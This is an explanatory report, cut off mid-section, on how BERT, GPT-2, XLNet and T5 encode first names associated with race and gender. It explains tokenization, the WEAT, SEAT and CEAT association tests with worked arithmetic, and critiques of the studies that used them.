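# How BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5 represent first names by race and gender

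## First names, subword tokens and contextual embeddings

BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5 are language models, neural networks that researchers at Google, OpenAI and Carnegie Mellon University trained on large collections of text in 2018 and 2019. These networks represent each word as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and words used in similar ways tend to have similar vectors. Since 2019, researchers have been measuring whether the vectors for first names differ with the race and gender that people associate with those names, partly because products such as Google Search have used models of this kind. Much larger systems have long since overtaken all four models, which this report covers as the subjects of past studies.

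Americans mostly associate the name Latisha with Black women and Nancy with white women. Replacing Latisha with Nancy in "I saw Latisha last week" changes the name's vector, but so would replacing Nancy with Susan, so a difference between two names reveals little about race or gender. An informative study needs to sort many names into groups and compare the groups on some measurement, such as how many pieces the model cuts a name into, how close the name's vector lies to the vectors of pleasant words, or how much that vector changes from one sentence to the next. It also needs to separate the social association from simpler properties of the string, especially how often the name occurs in the training text.

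Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, ran the only comparison that covers all four models, using 3,757 first names from US records. The overfitting result in the title is no longer supported, because Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a bug in the code and could no longer show the correlations behind it. The rest of the paper stands, and its choice of models and names shapes much of what follows.

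### The four models and their training texts

Wolfe and Caliskan used the 12-layer versions that the company Hugging Face distributes: bert-base-cased, gpt2, xlnet-base-cased and the encoder half of t5-base. "Cased" means the model keeps capital letters, so the name Will and the verb "will" are different strings.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on two tasks. In the main task, they picked 15 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random and had the model predict the originals from the text on both sides. They replaced 80 percent of the chosen tokens with a mask symbol and 10 percent with a random token, and left 10 percent unchanged. This mixture compensates for the absence of mask symbols when the model is later used. In the second task, the model classified whether one passage followed another in the source, which was true half the time. The training text was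 English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and BooksCorpus (800 million words), a collection of more than 11,000 free online books by unpublished authors.

GPT-2 has the simpler objective of predicting each token from the ones before it. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained it on WebText, a collection of about 8 million web documents totaling 40 gigabytes of text. To filter for quality, OpenAI used only pages linked from Reddit that had earned at least three "karma" points. It excluded Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training data, so the two models learned names from rather different kinds of text.

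XLNet is a hybrid. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, wanted the one-token-after-another prediction of GPT-2 with BERT's access to both sides of a word. Their solution was to vary the order of prediction while leaving the order of the words alone. A five-word sentence has 120 possible prediction orders, and training samples among them, so that over time every position gets predicted from many combinations of the others. Their example is "New York is a city", with New and York as the words to predict. BERT's objective is then

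log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | is a city),

which treats the two missing words as independent. If XLNet samples an order in which New comes just before York, its objective is

log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | New, is a city).

The same difference applies when a model has to predict more than one piece of a split first name at once.

Sources disagree about which text XLNet was trained on, and later arguments about name frequency depend on the answer. Yang and colleagues list five sources, totaling 32.89 billion tokens: Wikipedia (2.78 billion), BooksCorpus (1.09 billion), the newswire collection Giga5 (4.75 billion), and the web collections ClueWeb 2012-B (4.30 billion) and Common Crawl (19.97 billion). The base-sized models in their paper used only Wikipedia and BooksCorpus, and Hugging Face's model card for *XLNet (base-sized model)* lists only those two. But the notes that Yang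 and colleagues published with their code say that the base model they released, unlike the one in the paper, was trained on the full data. The developers' notes are the better authority, since Hugging Face's staff wrote the card because the developers had not. Wolfe and Caliskan also list all five sources, but they counted names for XLNet only in Wikipedia and BooksCorpus, which supply about 12 percent of the tokens, because the other three cost money or would have been hard to reconstruct.

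Google's T5 treats every task as generating text from text. It has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which generates the output. Its main training objective is span corruption, in which placeholders replace stretches of text of varying length and the decoder generates the missing text (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023). Google's researchers trained it on the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a filtered scrape of the web, and mixed in supervised tasks (*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities*, 2025). Wolfe and Caliskan took vectors only from the encoder, so their T5 results concern how the model represents a name in its input and don't show how it would use one in text it generates.

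### From a string to a contextual embedding

All four models process a name in the same stages. First, the tokenizer, a separate program with a fixed vocabulary, splits the sentence into tokens. For example, it might keep "Nancy" whole but split "Latisha" into "La" and "tisha" (this split is invented, and real splits vary by model). Nancy would then be singly tokenized, and Latisha would be multiply tokenized, with a tokenization length of two.

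The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table learned during training. This vector, the initial embedding, is the same in every sentence. Nancy is a single token with its own row in the table, but Latisha is split into pieces, and the row for its first piece, La, is also used for every other word that starts with that token. The model can therefore encode information specific to Latisha only later, when it combines the pieces. BERT also adds two vectors to the initial embedding, one for the token's position and one for which of the two input passages it belongs to.

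The 12 layers then update these vectors in sequence, each computing a token's new vector from its previous one and the vectors of other tokens, with weights that depend on the sentence. A given layer's output for a token is its contextual embedding, so Nancy has a different embedding in "I saw Nancy last week" than in a sentence about a funeral. Words on both sides of the name affect its embedding in BERT, XLNet and the T5 encoder, but only the words to its left do in GPT-2, where "last week" has no effect on the vector for Nancy. A comparison of GPT-2 with the other three therefore depends a good deal on where in the sentence the researcher puts the name.

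A name's vector also depends on the layer it is taken from. Wolfe and Caliskan cite evidence that a model trained to predict the next word loses information about the current word in its upper layers, where the vector mostly serves to predict the next one. So for their association tests, which compare how close a name is to two opposed sets of words, they chose the layer in each model whose word vectors best match human ratings of how pleasant words are. This semantic layer was layer 9 in BERT, 7 in GPT-2, 5 in XLNet and 12, the last, in the T5 encoder.

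### How tokenizers decide which names stay whole

Even an enormous vocabulary of whole words would miss most rare names. Transformer-XL, a predecessor of XLNet, had a vocabulary of more than 267,000 entries and used a single "unknown" symbol for every other word. Subword tokenizers need far fewer entries because they can build any rare word from smaller pieces. The four models use three different subword schemes.

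Byte-pair encoding, the method GPT-2 uses to split text into tokens, starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new symbol until the vocabulary is full. If a text contains only the name Nancy ten times and the name Latisha once, every adjacent pair of letters in Nancy occurs ten times and every pair in Latisha once, so the first four merges build Na, Nan, Nanc and Nancy. If the vocabulary has room for only those four merges, Nancy becomes one token while Latisha remains seven single-letter tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer follows the same principle, but it has a vocabulary of just over 50,000 entries and works on bytes, the units in which computers store characters.

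BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, also builds its vocabulary of 30,000 by merging smaller pieces, but it picks the pair whose merger most increases the probability of the training text under a simple language model. This favours pieces that occur together more often than expected from their separate frequencies. Frequency still matters, but less directly than in byte-pair encoding.

XLNet and T5 use SentencePiece, a program that treats the space between words as a character, so the original text can always be rebuilt from the tokens. SentencePiece can run byte-pair encoding or an algorithm called Unigram. The training script that Yang and colleagues published for XLNet selects Unigram with a vocabulary of 32,000 entries. Unigram starts with a large vocabulary of words and fragments, then repeatedly discards the entries whose removal least harms a language model built on that vocabulary, until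 the set number remains.

None of these procedures uses information about race or gender. They favor strings that are common in the text, which leads to differences between groups. Wolfe and Caliskan found that the share of names kept whole varies widely from one group of names to another. The string need not be common as a name. Cloud is a given name for some people in China, and a tokenizer will keep it whole because the word is common in writing about weather and computing.

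### One vector for a name in several pieces

Once a tokenizer has split a name, the researcher has several vectors where a comparison calls for one. There are three usual remedies. Let the vector for La be (1, 0) and the vector for tisha (0, 1):

- The mean of the pieces is (0.5, 0.5). It has as many numbers as the vector for Nancy, so the two names are directly comparable. Wolfe and Caliskan used the mean in their association tests for this reason.
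- Concatenation puts the pieces end to end, as (1, 0, 0, 1). It loses nothing, but the result is twice as long as Nancy's vector, and nobody can compute the similarity between the two. It works for comparing Latisha in one sentence with Latisha in another, which is where Wolfe and Caliskan used it.
- Keeping one piece only, usually the first or the last, gives (1, 0) or (0, 1). In GPT-2 the last piece is the natural choice, because its vector can draw on the earlier pieces while theirs cannot draw on it.

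The mean of a split name's subword vectors is a different kind of object from a single vector taken straight from the model, so averaging may explain part of any difference between split and whole names. Names in some groups are split more often than in others, so this effect could be mistaken for a difference in how the model represents the groups.

### Cosine similarity and Spearman's rho

Almost all the studies measure closeness between vectors by cosine similarity, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths:

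cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the products of matching entries add up to 12 + 12 = 24. Each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or .96. The cosine between (3, 4) and (6, 8) is 1 because they point the same way. The cosine between (3, 4) and a vector at right angles to it, such as (−4, 3), is 0, and with the opposite vector, (−3, −4), it is −1. For concatenated names, if the vectors for all the pieces have equal length, the cosine for the whole name is the average of the cosines for its pieces. For example, .9 for La and .7 for tisha give .8 for Latisha.

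A high cosine similarity means little on its own. Wolfe and Caliskan cite earlier work which found that contextual embeddings point in a narrow range of directions, increasingly so in the upper layers of BERT and GPT-2, where even unrelated words can have a high cosine similarity. A difference between two cosines from the same layer of the same model can be informative.

To relate such scores to something else, usually name frequency (how often a name occurs in the training text), Wolfe and Caliskan used Spearman's rho. It correlates rankings instead of raw values. Take five imaginary names that occur 40, 300, 2,000, 9,000 and 150,000 times and have scores of .95, .93, .90, .82 and .85 on some measure. From lowest to highest, the frequencies rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the scores rank 5, 4, 3, 1, 2. With no ties, and with d standing for the difference between a name's two ranks,

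rho = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 38) / (5 × 24) = −.9.

The more common names tend to score lower, with one exception at the top. Rho depends only on rank order, so it would be exactly the same if the most common name had occurred 15 million times instead of 150,000. This suits name counts, which range from a handful to hundreds of thousands. Wolfe and Caliskan chose rho because the effects they observed appeared mainly on a logarithmic scale.

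### Names as stand-ins for race and gender

To classify first names by race and gender, researchers need records that link the names to both. No single US source does this well, and the census publishes racial breakdowns only for surnames. Wolfe and Caliskan therefore used two sources. They took race from a list that the economist Konstantinos Tzioumis compiled in 2018 from three sets of mortgage records, in which applicants had stated their own race. They took gender from Social Security Administration counts of names given to children born in 1990. Other researchers take race from voter files, since several southern US states ask people for their race when they register to vote.

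Each name then gets the label of whichever race and gender has the most bearers. The result is a name group, the set of names that mostly belong to people of one race and gender in that dataset. Wolfe and Caliskan's groups are very uneven:

| | Female names | Male names |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 156 | 263 |
| Black | 37 | 32 |
| Hispanic | 189 | 243 |
| White | 1,621 | 1,216 |

Only 69 of the 3,757 names count as Black. Wolfe and Caliskan attribute the surplus of white names to the make-up of the US population and to white Americans' easier access to mortgages. The majority rule makes the imbalance worse. If white applicants outnumber Black applicants ten to one, and a name is three times as common among Black applicants, ten of every 13 people with that name are white, so it counts as white. The 69 names are therefore those with an unusually strong association with Black applicants, and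 any finding about Black names is based on them.

Some labels are also weaker than others. Of the children named Taylor in the 1990 birth records, 7,258 were girls and 6,577 were boys, so the rule labels the name female although only 52 percent of its bearers were girls. Most names are less evenly split. More than 80 percent have at least 70 percent of their bearers in one racial group, and about 70 percent occur for one gender only. The two sources describe largely different people, because the mortgage applications are from 2007 and 2010, when people born in 1990 were 17 and 20.

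Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, object to much of this practice because names are unreliable indicators of identity. Andrea is usually a boy's name in Italy and a girl's name in Germany, people change their names, and Black and white parents in the US often choose the same ones. They argue that labeling a name by its majority group introduces systematic error, and that dropping ambiguous names biases the selection. They cite a test by Lockhart and colleagues on nearly 20,000 social science authors who had reported their own identity. Software that infers race from names misclassified Filipino, Black, and Middle Eastern and North African authors 55 to 75 percent of the time, but white, Chinese and Korean authors less than 10 percent of the time. Gautam (2026), in *Fair and Faithful Processing of Referring Expressions in English*, again criticizes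 the assumption that names "map one-to-one to their referents' race and gender".

Wolfe and Caliskan had anticipated the objection three years earlier. They call their work an exposure study, a term from the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow for research that presents "a cue or signal that generates some reaction". The cue here is the name, so it does not matter whether any particular Latisha is Black, just as it does not matter in an experiment that sends employers identical job applications under different names.

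This reply seems right as far as it goes, and Gautam and colleagues largely accept it. They think researchers may study what models associate with names but shouldn't draw conclusions about real people from their names alone. The reply does limit what the findings can mean. Nancy counts as a white female name in these data, so no result about name groups describes how a model would treat a Black woman called Nancy. Wolfe and Caliskan also relied on mortgage records, which show who has a name. This may not match what the text on Reddit-linked web pages or in Wikipedia associates with the name, which they did not measure. They concede that rare words unrelated to race or gender might show the same differences in tokenization and context as rare names.

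## Word association tests with names in BERT and GPT-2

The first association tests on names in BERT and GPT-2 adapted the Implicit Association Test, a psychology experiment introduced in 1998. In it, people pair words from different categories as fast as they can, and a faster response counts as a sign that the person associates the two. People pair pleasant words with flowers faster than with insects. Similarly, 26 participants found it easier to pair pleasant words with names common among white Americans than with names common among Black Americans.

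*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which adapts the Implicit Association Test by replacing participants with word vectors and response times with cosine similarity. The vectors came from GloVe, an older method that gives each word a single vector for all contexts. The later tests on BERT and GPT-2 apply the WEAT formulas to vectors from those models.

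### The WEAT formulas in a worked example

WEAT needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as white and Black names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B)

Take two names and four attribute words, with invented cosines:

| | love | peace | murder | filth |
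|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nancy | .30 | .26 | .14 | .10 |
| Latisha | .22 | .18 | .16 | .12 |

Nancy scores .28 − .12 = .16 and Latisha scores .20 − .14 = .06. Both names are closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, but Nancy's score is .10 higher. A positive WEAT result means only that the white names lean further towards the pleasant words than the Black names do, not that the model places Black names near unpleasant words.

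The effect size d divides that gap by the spread of the scores:

d = (mean s over X − mean s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

The standard deviation of .16 and .06 is .071, so d = .10/.071 = 1.41. This looks like a large effect, but it is an artifact of having only two names. If Latisha had scored .159, the gap would shrink to .001, the standard deviation would shrink with it, and d would still be 1.41. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that with one target word on each side, d always takes its maximum value in one direction or the other. (Their maximum is 2 because they use a slightly different standard deviation.)

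So the test needs more names. Suppose Emily scores .10 and Ebony .08. The white names now average .13 and the Black names .07. The standard deviation of all four scores is .043, so d = .06/.043, or about 1.39. With many names, the maximum d is close to 2. A value near 2 means that the two groups' scores hardly overlap, even if the gap in cosine is tiny.

A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce the gap. It uses the sum of the scores in X minus the sum in Y, which is .26 − .14 = .12 for these four names. The names can be split into two labeled pairs in six ways, which give differences of .12, .08, .04, −.04, −.08 and −.12. The p-value is the share of these that are at least as large as the observed difference, so p = 1/6, or .17. This is the smallest p-value possible with four names, so they can never give a significant result. Eight names on each side can be arranged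 in 12,870 ways, which is enough for a result to reach significance.

This p-value is one-sided. If the Black names had the higher scores and the real statistic were −.12, all six arrangements would give a statistic at least that large, so p would be 1. A two-sided test ignores the sign and gives 2/6 in both cases. The documentation for PsychWordVec's *test_WEAT*, a function in the statistical language R, recommends the two-sided test as more conservative, but Caliskan and colleagues used the one-sided test and the studies of BERT and GPT-2 followed them.

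### What WEAT found in older word vectors

Caliskan and colleagues compared 32 white names and 32 Black names against 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, and found that the white names were closer to the pleasant words (d = 1.41). They repeated the test with names from a field experiment in which résumés with white names received 50 percent more interview offers than identical résumés with Black names. The effect size was 1.50, or 1.28 with a shorter list of pleasant and unpleasant words. Men's names were closer than women's names to career words as opposed to family words (d = 1.81). For 50 androgynous names, a single-word variant of the score correlated at .84 with the percentage of each name's bearers who were women.

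Caliskan and colleagues started with 50 names per group. They dropped 18 Black names that were too rare in GloVe's 840 billion tokens of web text to have a vector, and removed 18 white names at random to match. The result of 1.41 therefore describes the more common Black names. The same test gave only .58 on a second set of vectors from a smaller collection of news text. They note that names are rarer in that text and the statistics noisier.

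They also warn against comparing d with the effect sizes from human participants, because the "subjects" in WEAT are words. Ethayarajh and colleagues raise a more damaging objection. They proved that, for vectors like GloVe's, a word with no real association can get a nonzero score when the two attribute words differ in frequency. Pairs like "man" and "woman" are roughly balanced, but pleasant and unpleasant words may not be. They also showed that the choice of attribute words can reverse a result. "Door" scored as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they were "man" and "woman". Those tests used one word per set, and longer lists should be harder to manipulate.

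WEAT is still used. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied it to job advertisements in two recent embedding models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding, and found gender effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45.

### From words to neutral sentences

WEAT requires one fixed vector per word, but BERT and GPT-2 give a word a different vector in each sentence. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) solved this by comparing whole sentences. Its Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each name into eight templates that add as little meaning as possible, such as "This is Adam.", "Adam is here." and "The person's name is Adam." The attribute words get similar templates ("This is evil."). SEAT uses the same formulas as WEAT, with sentence vectors in place of word vectors.

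For BERT, the sentence vector was the top-layer vector of the marker at the start of every input. For GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, it was the top-layer vector of the last token.

May and colleagues found much weaker associations between names and other words in BERT than in GloVe. When they tested white and Black names with pleasant and unpleasant words, the effect size (d) in BERT-large was −.11 for names alone and .05 for sentences, compared with 1.41 and .52 in GloVe. For men's and women's names with career and family words, the effect sizes in BERT-large were .21 for names alone and .08 for sentences. None of the four BERT results was significant.

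They did not conclude that BERT was free of such associations, because this kind of test can confirm an association but not rule one out. Some of their results also made little sense. Associating men with mathematics and women with the arts is nearly the same stereotype as associating men with science and women with the arts, yet in BERT the p-value was .00001 for the first and .14 for the second. They suggest that the templates may carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity may suit these models badly. Other researchers later addressed the first problem by using many natural sentences. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes whitening the vectors before the test, a transformation meant to correct for the narrow range of directions in contextual embeddings.

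The templates also make it too easy for an effect to reach statistical significance. Thirty-two names in eight templates make 256 sentences per group, and the permutation test treats each sentence as a separate item. An effect must reach about .58 to be significant at the .01 level with 32 items per group, but only about .21 with 256. The eight sentences about Nancy are nearly identical, so together they provide little more evidence about white names in general than the name alone does. This probably explains why May and colleagues got more significant results from sentences than from single words, although the effects for single words tended to be larger.

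### The vector of the name itself

Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, suspected that a sentence vector hides associations because it mixes the name with the words around it. They reused the sentences of May and colleagues but measured the name's own vector in each sentence (its contextual embedding). They tested seven models, including BERT-base, BERT-large and the GPT-2 models with 117 million and 345 million parameters. Wolfe and Caliskan later studied BERT-base and the smaller GPT-2.

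Tan and Celis report 92 association tests, which cover 28 combinations of target and attribute words. Each combination counts as three or five tests because they ran it on the word alone, on the sentence vector and on the word's vector within the sentence, in some cases with a second set of templates. Six of the 31 race tests, nine of the 34 gender tests and three of the 21 tests that combine race and gender use group terms such as "man" and "woman" instead of names.

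The table gives the share of tests with a significant effect in the expected direction, at the .01 level:

| Tests | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 117M | GPT-2 345M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (31) | .58 | .58 | .42 | .42 |
| Gender (34) | .32 | .12 | .24 | .15 |
| Race and gender combined (21) | .71 | .38 | .29 | .10 |
| Disability and age (6) | .00 | .00 | .33 | .17 |
| All (92) | .48 | .33 | .32 | .23 |

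The text of the paper swaps the overall figures for the two BERT models, but the table must be right, because its categories add up to 44 significant tests for BERT-base and 30 for BERT-large. The larger model in both families therefore had fewer significant results, though Tan and Celis caution that two sizes per family are too few to establish a trend. GloVe had a higher overall share of significant results than any of these models, at .58.

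If there were no associations, about one test in a hundred would be significant, so chance alone does not explain these shares, even allowing for the inflated number of sentences. Tan and Celis conclude that the models may encode racial bias more strongly than gender bias. That comparison is less certain because neither May and colleagues nor Tan and Celis controlled for name frequency. The gender tests compare common names like John and Paul with common names like Amy and Lisa, while the race tests compare common white names with Black names that are often rare. A model might place rare names further from pleasant words regardless of the race of the people who have them.

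Tan and Celis also looked for a link between bias and the training text. Male pronouns outnumber female ones by more than three to one in Wikipedia and in a released sample of WebText, but only by about 1.4 to one in BooksCorpus. They then tested men's and women's names against stereotypically male and female occupations. With the name's own vector, the effect was .98 in BERT-base, .67 in BERT-large, .27 and .43 in the two GPT-2 models, and .10 in GPT, which was trained only on BooksCorpus. They take this as support for the view that bias passes from the text into the vectors. But with the sentence vector, GPT had by far the largest effect of the five, 1.74, so the pattern depends on which vector is used.

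### How the choice of vector changes the verdict

The same dependence runs through the whole study. The test of white and Black names with pleasant and unpleasant words gave these effect sizes:

| | Name alone | Sentence vector | Name's vector in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | .38 | .73 | .93 |
| BERT-large | .63 | 1.04 | .21 |
| GPT-2 117M | 1.34 | −.14 | .63 |
| GPT-2 345M | .54 | −.30 | 1.22 |

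When the test uses the sentence vector, BERT-large has the strongest association and GPT-2 has a slight one in the opposite direction. The larger GPT-2 has the strongest association when the test uses the name's vector instead, and BERT-large has the weakest.

Across the six contextual models, Tan and Celis counted 93 cases in which a test was significant with the sentence vector, the name's vector or both. Tests without names used the vector of the group term or other target word in place of the name's vector. Of the 93 cases, 34 were significant only with the name's vector, 24 only with the sentence vector, and 35 with both. Tan and Celis recommend using both vectors, which catches more associations but also gives each one two chances to reach significance.

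Even the same test on the same kind of vector can give different results. For white and Black names in BERT-large, May and colleagues got .05 with the sentence vector, while Tan and Celis got 1.04. Their results almost match for GloVe and another model, ELMo, so a difference in the software that ran BERT seems the most likely cause.

Using the name's own vector causes problems, mostly in GPT-2. When the tokenizer split a name, Tan and Celis used the vector of its first piece, which can draw on the later pieces in BERT but not in GPT-2. When Latisha is split into La and tisha, GPT-2 gives it the same vector in "This is Latisha" as it would give any other name starting with the token La in that position. For split names, the GPT-2 tests therefore compare first pieces rather than whole names. Three of the eight templates also begin with the name, so in GPT-2 all three produce the same vector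 for a given name. Tan and Celis also took their vectors from the top layer, which Wolfe and Caliskan later avoided in their own association tests on GPT-2.

There is still no agreed choice of vector. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), a software package for such tests, lets the user pick the sentence marker, the first piece of the word or the mean of all its pieces. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, compared many bias measures for models like BERT and found that results depend heavily on the templates, the word lists and the choice of vector. They advise against measures based on embeddings and prefer to test how a model performs on actual tasks. Among embedding measures, though, there is some support for Tan and Celis's switch from sentence vectors to word vectors. *How Far Can It Go?* (2023) cites later work by Delobelle and colleagues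 in which word vectors gave more consistent results and were less sensitive to the template.

### Effects in the unexpected direction

Tan and Celis report that every significant effect was positive, meaning in line with the stereotype, and that no negative effect was significant. Their test was one-sided, so only positive effects could be significant. In the smaller GPT-2, white names given alone were closer than Black names to pleasant words (d = 1.34). When the same names were tested on career and family words, the Black names were closer to career words (d = −1.34). With 32 names on each side, both effects are more than five standard deviations from what shuffled names would give, but the negative one has a p-value close to 1, so it doesn't count as significant.

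*Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) explains that a negative effect with a one-sided p-value above .95 would be significant if the two groups were swapped. The shares in the table of 92 tests therefore include only stereotypical associations. They leave out any strong associations in the opposite direction, so a model with many of both would look the same in the table as a model with only stereotypical ones.

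### Black women's names

Tan and Celis studied race and gender together by sorting names into four groups (white men, white women, Black men and Black women) and comparing pairs of groups by how close their names were to pleasant and unpleasant words. In each cell below, the first number uses the sentence vector and the second uses the name's own vector. A positive number means that the group named first is closer to the pleasant words.

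| | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 117M | GPT-2 345M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women, Black women | 1.35 / .98 | .00 / −.12 | −.75 / .09 | −.75 / .41 |
| Black men, Black women | .89 / −.43 | .00 / −.10 | −.66 / .31 | −.88 / −.23 |
| White men, Black women | 1.48 / .42 | 1.68 / .26 | −.56 / −.43 | −.78 / .16 |
| White men, Black men | .94 / .85 | 1.05 / .43 | .17 / −.56 | .21 / −.49 |
| White men, white women | .14 / −.59 | −.05 / .50 | .28 / −.31 | −.07 / −.03 |

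Tan and Celis conclude that the bias against Black women exceeds the bias against Black men or white women. BERT's sentence vectors fit this conclusion. In BERT-base, white men's names differ from Black women's by 1.48, from Black men's by .94 and from white women's by .14. Names given alone also fit it in both BERT models and the smaller GPT-2, where white men's and Black women's names differ by 1.19, 1.26 and 1.64 respectively. But with the name's own vector, which Tan and Celis introduced, both BERT models separate white men's names from Black men's more than from Black women's.

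GPT-2's sentence vectors show the opposite pattern. In both model sizes, Black women's names are closer to the pleasant words than any other group's names are, with effect sizes of .56 to .88. Because the test was one-sided, none of these effects could count as significant.

Ranking effect sizes this way is also problematic because each d is the gap divided by the spread of its own set of names. A larger d for Black women's names can therefore come from a wider gap or from a more uniform set of names. Tan and Celis did not test whether the differences between the effect sizes were significant.

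Another test concerns the stereotype of the angry Black woman. May and colleagues built it from 15 white women's names, such as Molly and Claire, 15 Black women's names, such as Keisha and Tamika, 18 adjectives from writing about the stereotype, such as "loud" and "hostile", and 18 opposites. They found no significant effect in BERT-large. For the same model, Tan and Celis found an effect of 1.69 for names alone, but .00 with the sentence vector and .08 with the name's own vector. This is one of three tests with Black women's names that gave exactly .00 for BERT-large's sentence vectors, which may point to a fault in the run. In GPT-2, the effects were .87 and .21 for names alone and near zero or negative otherwise.

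BERT-base is the exception, because its results hold across the different vectors. The stereotype test gave 1.23 for names alone, 1.62 with the sentence vector and 1.34 with the name's own vector. The comparison of white and Black women's names on pleasantness was nearly as steady, at 1.13, 1.35 and .98. This consistency makes these the study's firmest results on Black women's names. They could still partly reflect the particular names used, since Precious and Ebony are also ordinary English words, and Latanya and Lakisha are much rarer in text than Emily and Emma.

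## The same association tests over many sentences

A template score depends on a few artificial sentences, and small changes to their wording can change it. Delobelle and colleagues compared templates in tests of gender and professions on BERT. "There is the ..." and "The ... is there" contain the same words, but with sentence vectors their scores had a slight negative correlation across different lists of professions. *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (Guo and Caliskan, 2020) replaces templates with sentences that people wrote. Its contextualized embedding association test (CEAT) computes thousands of effect sizes instead of one.

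### How CEAT works

The sentences come from 500 million Reddit comments from 2014. The procedure is as follows:

1. For every name and attribute word in the test, collect comments that contain it and keep about four words on either side.
2. Run each excerpt through the model and store the word's top-layer vector. If the tokenizer splits the word, use the vector of the last piece.
3. Draw one stored vector at random for every word. Nancy's might come from a comment about a funeral and Latisha's from one about football.
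4. Compute the effect size d from these vectors with the WEAT formula.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 10,000 effect sizes, then combine them.

If a name occurs in fewer than 10,000 comments, some of its vectors are sampled more than once, so the rarest names have the least varied contexts.

To combine the results, Guo and Caliskan treat each draw as a separate study and apply a random-effects model, a method from meta-analysis that allows the true effect to differ between studies. The combined effect size is a weighted average:

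CES = Σ vᵢESᵢ / Σ vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

ESᵢ is the effect size in draw i, Vᵢ is the variance of the names' association scores within that draw, and σ² is the variance between draws. With N draws and Wᵢ = 1/Vᵢ, the estimate of σ² is

σ² = (Q − (N − 1)) / c, or 0 if that is negative, where

Q = Σ WᵢESᵢ² − (Σ WᵢESᵢ)² / Σ Wᵢ and c = Σ Wᵢ − Σ Wᵢ² / Σ Wᵢ.

Suppose three draws give effect sizes of .8, .5 and .2, with variances of .01, .01 and .02. Then Q = 12.6, c = 160 and σ² = 10.6/160 = .066. The weights are 13.1, 13.1 and 11.6, and the combined effect size is .51. The plain average is .50, so the weighting hardly matters when the effect sizes differ much more than the variances Vᵢ would explain.

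The p-value is less useful because the standard error, √(1/Σvᵢ), shrinks as draws are added. It is .16 for these three draws but would be .003 for 10,000 similar ones, which would make a combined effect of .01 significant at the .001 level. Guo and Caliskan report that five of their tests were significant with 10,000 draws but not with 1,000, although no combined effect changed by as much as .1. As with the templates, adding sentences about the same names provides little evidence about other names.

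### Results for names in BERT and GPT-2

Guo and Caliskan tested the 12-layer cased BERT and the smallest GPT-2. They ran each test twice, once with separate random sentences for each model and once with the same sentences for all models. The last two rows are controls, which compare things nearly everyone finds pleasant with things nearly everyone finds unpleasant.

| | BERT, separate | BERT, same | GPT-2, separate | GPT-2, same |
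|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names, pleasantness | .44 | .31 | −.19 | .09 |
| White and Black names from the résumé experiment, pleasantness | .47 | .49 | −.23 | −.13 |
| The same résumé names, shorter word list | .02 | .07 | −.21 | −.01 |
| Men's and women's names, career and family | .92 | .41 | .36 | .34 |
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | .97 | .64 | .14 | .21 |
| Musical instruments and weapons, pleasantness | .94 | .54 | −.27 | −.21 |

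The four name tests gave effects between 1.28 and 1.81 in GloVe. In BERT, the effects are all positive but smaller, and the racial effect for the résumé names almost disappears with the shorter list of pleasant and unpleasant words. In GPT-2, the effect in the first test is positive in one set of sentences and negative in the other, with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰ in both.

Guo and Caliskan conclude that GPT-2 is the least biased of the models they studied, but the controls make this doubtful. By the same measure, GPT-2 places weapons closer to pleasant words than it places musical instruments, and a test that misses such an obvious association could easily miss a racial one. Guo and Caliskan attribute GPT-2's low scores to its top-layer vectors, which depend more heavily on the surrounding sentence than BERT's do. That would weaken every association, harmless or not, so the low scores may not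 reflect less bias.

Guo and Caliskan also compared white men's names with Black women's names, using words that people in an earlier survey had linked to each group, such as "rich" and "arrogant" for white men and "loud" and "confident" for Black women. The effects were .77 and .98 in BERT and .02 and −.19 in GPT-2. A similar test with Mexican American women's names gave .68 and .51 in BERT and .38 and .32 in GPT-2. Guo and Caliskan infer that people who belong to two disadvantaged groups face the strongest bias. But these tests change the attribute words along with the names, and people already associate those words with the groups, so the larger effects in BERT may come from the words.

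### Templates compared with Reddit sentences

Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, reran the competing methods on the same versions of BERT and GPT-2. They found a bug in May and colleagues' code, which Tan and Celis had reused. The bug made ELMo process sentences letter by letter instead of word by word, which distorted both studies' ELMo scores but did not affect BERT or GPT-2.

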